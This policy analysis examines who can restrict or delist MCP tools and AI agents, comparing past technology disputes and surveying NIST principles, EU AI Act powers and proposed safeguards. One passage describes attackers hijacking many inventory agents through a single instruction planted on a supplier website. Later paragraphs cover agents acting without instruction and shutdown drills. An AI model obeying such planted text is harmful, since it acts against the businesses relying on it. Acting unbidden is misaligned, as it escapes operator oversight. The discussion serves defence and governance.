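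When Google redesigned Chrome's interface for browser extensions, it used its control of a popular client to change what other companies' software could do. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, use the redesign, called Manifest V3, to show how a technical decision can determine whose interests a tool serves.

Under the old interface, an ad blocker could inspect each request the browser was about to send and cancel it. Under Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2019 and enforced in stages, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Google also limited the number and complexity of the rules, so Chrome could no longer run in full the lists of advertising addresses that volunteers maintained. Google didn't ban any ad blocker, and the volunteers could continue their work.

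Google gave security and speed as its reasons. The old interface had given malicious extensions the same broad powers as legitimate ones, and researchers had found that about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList, the main shared list, went unused in typical browsing. But Google also sells more of the advertising that ad blockers remove than anyone else. Extension developers still disagree about how much blocking ability the change removed.

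People who wanted the old ad blockers could switch browsers. Firefox kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. Brave, which is based on the same code as Chrome, built ad blocking into the browser. But switching doesn't change what Chrome allows for everyone else.

An AI company could narrow MCP in a similar way without changing the specification or banning a server. For example, a popular assistant could start limiting each outside server to five tools while leaving its maker's own tools unlimited. The company could truthfully say that models choose more accurately from a short list. An outside calendar service with 12 tools would still appear in the directory, but it would do less than the assistant's own calendar.

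Users can avoid such a limit more easily if they can switch to another client. MCP's specification is openly licensed, so anyone can write one. But Gamba and colleagues point out that providers host most agents on their own computers and decide which servers those agents may call.

### When a safety control can also exclude

The other three histories that Gamba and colleagues compare show different ways of losing, or keeping, the ability to challenge a technical decision:

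| Technology | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spam filters | Volunteers ran public lists of addresses that sent spam. Large email providers later replaced them with filters trained on private data. |
| Recommender systems | Platforms controlled the data, the software and its goals from the start, so outsiders never had a working alternative. |
| Robo-advisors | Automated investment services had to follow existing financial rules, which regulators make with public comment and courts can review. |

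Spam filtering is the closest parallel to blocking harmful tools. Public blocklists had fairly clear criteria, and a sender could ask to be removed. They also made mistakes, sometimes blocking a whole range of internet addresses to stop a few abusers. Private filters catch spam much better, but they don't tell senders why a message failed to arrive, and small senders have lost most of their ability to challenge the rules. Gamba and colleagues say they can't tell from their cases whether better filtering required this loss.

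Financial regulation kept a formal way to object, but companies could still put their own interests first. Audits of robo-advisors found that some questions about a customer's attitude to risk had no visible effect on the result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

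Gamba and colleagues conclude from these histories that people can keep challenging a technology's rules under three conditions. Outsiders must be able to see enough to judge the technology, they need infrastructure that the dominant company doesn't control, and they need a formal way to object. On the first condition, MCP's design discussions are public, but usually only the company running an agent can read its tool calls. MCP partly meets the second because anyone can run a client or server. It has no formal way for a user to contest a decision about the specification.

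The researchers chose the four cases themselves, so the cases can suggest these conditions but can't test them. They also measure success by how much influence users have, and they leave out users who want to do harm. Those users are central to confinement, because an assistant that obeys its user perfectly could help that user commit fraud.

A company that can block a fraudster's payment tool can block a competitor's the same way. A government could also press the company to block a tool for political reasons. The developer of ICEBlock said this happened when Apple removed that app. Judging a block therefore requires knowing the reason and the evidence for it.

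Making every block slow and difficult would also be dangerous. If npm had needed to hold a hearing before removing the malicious Postmark server, more people could have downloaded it in the meantime. A better rule for emergencies would let the operator block a tool immediately, then require the operator to give reasons and restore the tool if the block was a mistake.

### What NIST and the European Commission can do

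In February 2026 the US government began trying to shape agent standards, relying on voluntary cooperation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, works with the developers of open protocols, and funds research on agent identity. The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how existing login standards should apply to agents and what support they saw for MCP.

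NIST published ten principles for AI agent identity and authorization on October 27, based on more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet all ten, and it is still working on a practical guide. The principles could influence how companies build clients, gateways and servers, but NIST can't order anyone to remove a tool.

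The European Commission has stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026 and apply mainly to companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider. These rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to a European Commission guide.

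If the Commission had a model withdrawn, every European product that relied on it would need a different model. The MCP servers those products used would keep running, and a business could connect the new model to them. A calendar company that only runs a server isn't a model provider, so Article 93 doesn't apply to it. The Commission might ask a provider to limit its model's use of tools to reduce risk, but Article 93's list of measures doesn't mention tools. Gamba and colleagues note that the AI Act never uses the term "agentic systems".

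National authorities in the EU have a separate power over high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers some uses in areas such as hiring and education. The European Commission's *Article 83* allows them to restrict or withdraw a system if its provider fails to correct problems such as missing documentation. This power could extend to the client, because a system includes more than its model. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't provide a general way to restrict ordinary office assistants.

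### Chan's case for limited government involvement

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems agents need. Chan, who also led the work on lock-in in agent infrastructure, argues that customers will pay for agents that they can control and that work well with other services. Companies therefore have a reason to offer permissions that users can revoke, or a way to undo an agent's actions.

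The incentive is weaker for risks that spread beyond the customer. If many businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack all of those agents by planting one instruction on a supplier's website. A business choosing an agent has little reason to pay extra to protect the others. Chan suggests that companies could pool anonymous data to detect such failures, and that emergency "circuit breakers" could temporarily restrict what agents do. US regulators standardized circuit breakers for stock markets after the crash of 1987.

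Chan finds only one task that clearly requires governments, which is giving agents' users a way to verify official identity documents. Otherwise, Chan recommends that governments monitor whether agent infrastructure is secure, treats different companies' agents fairly and works with competing systems. If it falls short, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to set standards, or create a trusted institution to provide what is missing. Chan doesn't think major intervention is justified yet, and warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such infrastructure.

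Chan saw no clear evidence that infrastructure owners were favouring particular agents. Amazon, which builds its own shopping tools, has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked Muse, Meta's personal assistant. This is the kind of behaviour Chan wants governments to watch. A regulator would have to examine Amazon's security complaints about both products before concluding that the company had treated its rivals unfairly.

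These measures reach different parts of the chain:

| Measure | Model | Client | Registry | Tool or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Indirectly, if it uses the model | No | No |
| National powers over high-risk systems | As part of the system | As part of the system | No | Only if it is part of the system |
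| Chan's circuit breakers (proposed) | No | Possibly | No | Yes, such as a stock exchange that stops agents from trading |

None of the measures in force lets an official simply order a registry to delist a harmful MCP server, though other laws might. The US law against TikTok applied to app stores and hosting companies, so a legislature can pass a law that covers registries and hosts.

### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that don't

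Some protections against misuse of these powers already exist, but they cover only parts of the chain:

| Safeguard | What exists | What is missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds for removal | The official MCP Registry publishes its grounds | Anthropic can remove software from its directory for any reason |
| Appeal | Model providers have procedural rights against the Commission | Gamba and colleagues propose a way to challenge MCP's specification when it harms users |
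| Several independent operators | Anyone can run an MCP client, server or catalogue | Gamba and colleagues suggest legal support if small operators can't compete with hosted agents |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | US agencies recommend drills to organizations that train or test advanced agents | NIST may organize exercises for a wider group |

The European safeguards are the most developed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the passage that gives model providers the same procedural rights as companies facing EU product-safety measures. These include the right to be told the exact grounds for a decision and, except in urgent cases, to respond before it is made. They don't protect a shop that would lose its assistant if the provider withdrew the model.

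For MCP itself, Gamba and colleagues want representatives of users and the public to have a formal role in the AAIF. They also want outsiders, including public bodies, to be able to audit agents' tool calls, because someone who challenges a decision needs evidence. Records of these calls could contain private messages and customer data, so an audit system would need to limit who can see them. A conflict-of-interest policy would be simpler to introduce. Bucknall and colleagues found none in the AAIF's charter, whereas the CNCF's charter commits that foundation to neutrality.

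Having several independent operators protects against unfair exclusion but makes justified removal less effective. If one directory wrongly delists the calendar company's server, users can still find it in another, but they can also still find a server that was delisted for stealing email. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes a related gap inside businesses. When a company revokes an agent's access to a tool, there is no common standard for sending that decision to every vendor's platform, so staff have to build the connections themselves. With a shared format, an urgent warning could be sent to many operators at once, and each could still decide whether to act on it.

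Rehearsals carry less risk of abuse, because they test a control without permanently excluding anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends drills, along with ways to block or stop agents quickly. The guidance covers agents that take serious actions without being instructed to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that after such an incident, operators should check that their shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. (The three agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, following a presidential order.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents more generally.

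These practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at AI developers, but an ordinary business could adopt the idea. The shop could cut off its assistant for two hours on a quiet morning and see whether it still issues any refunds. If it does, it has a route the shop has missed. If it doesn't, the shop can count how many refunds its staff issue by hand and how many customers are still waiting when the assistant comes back.
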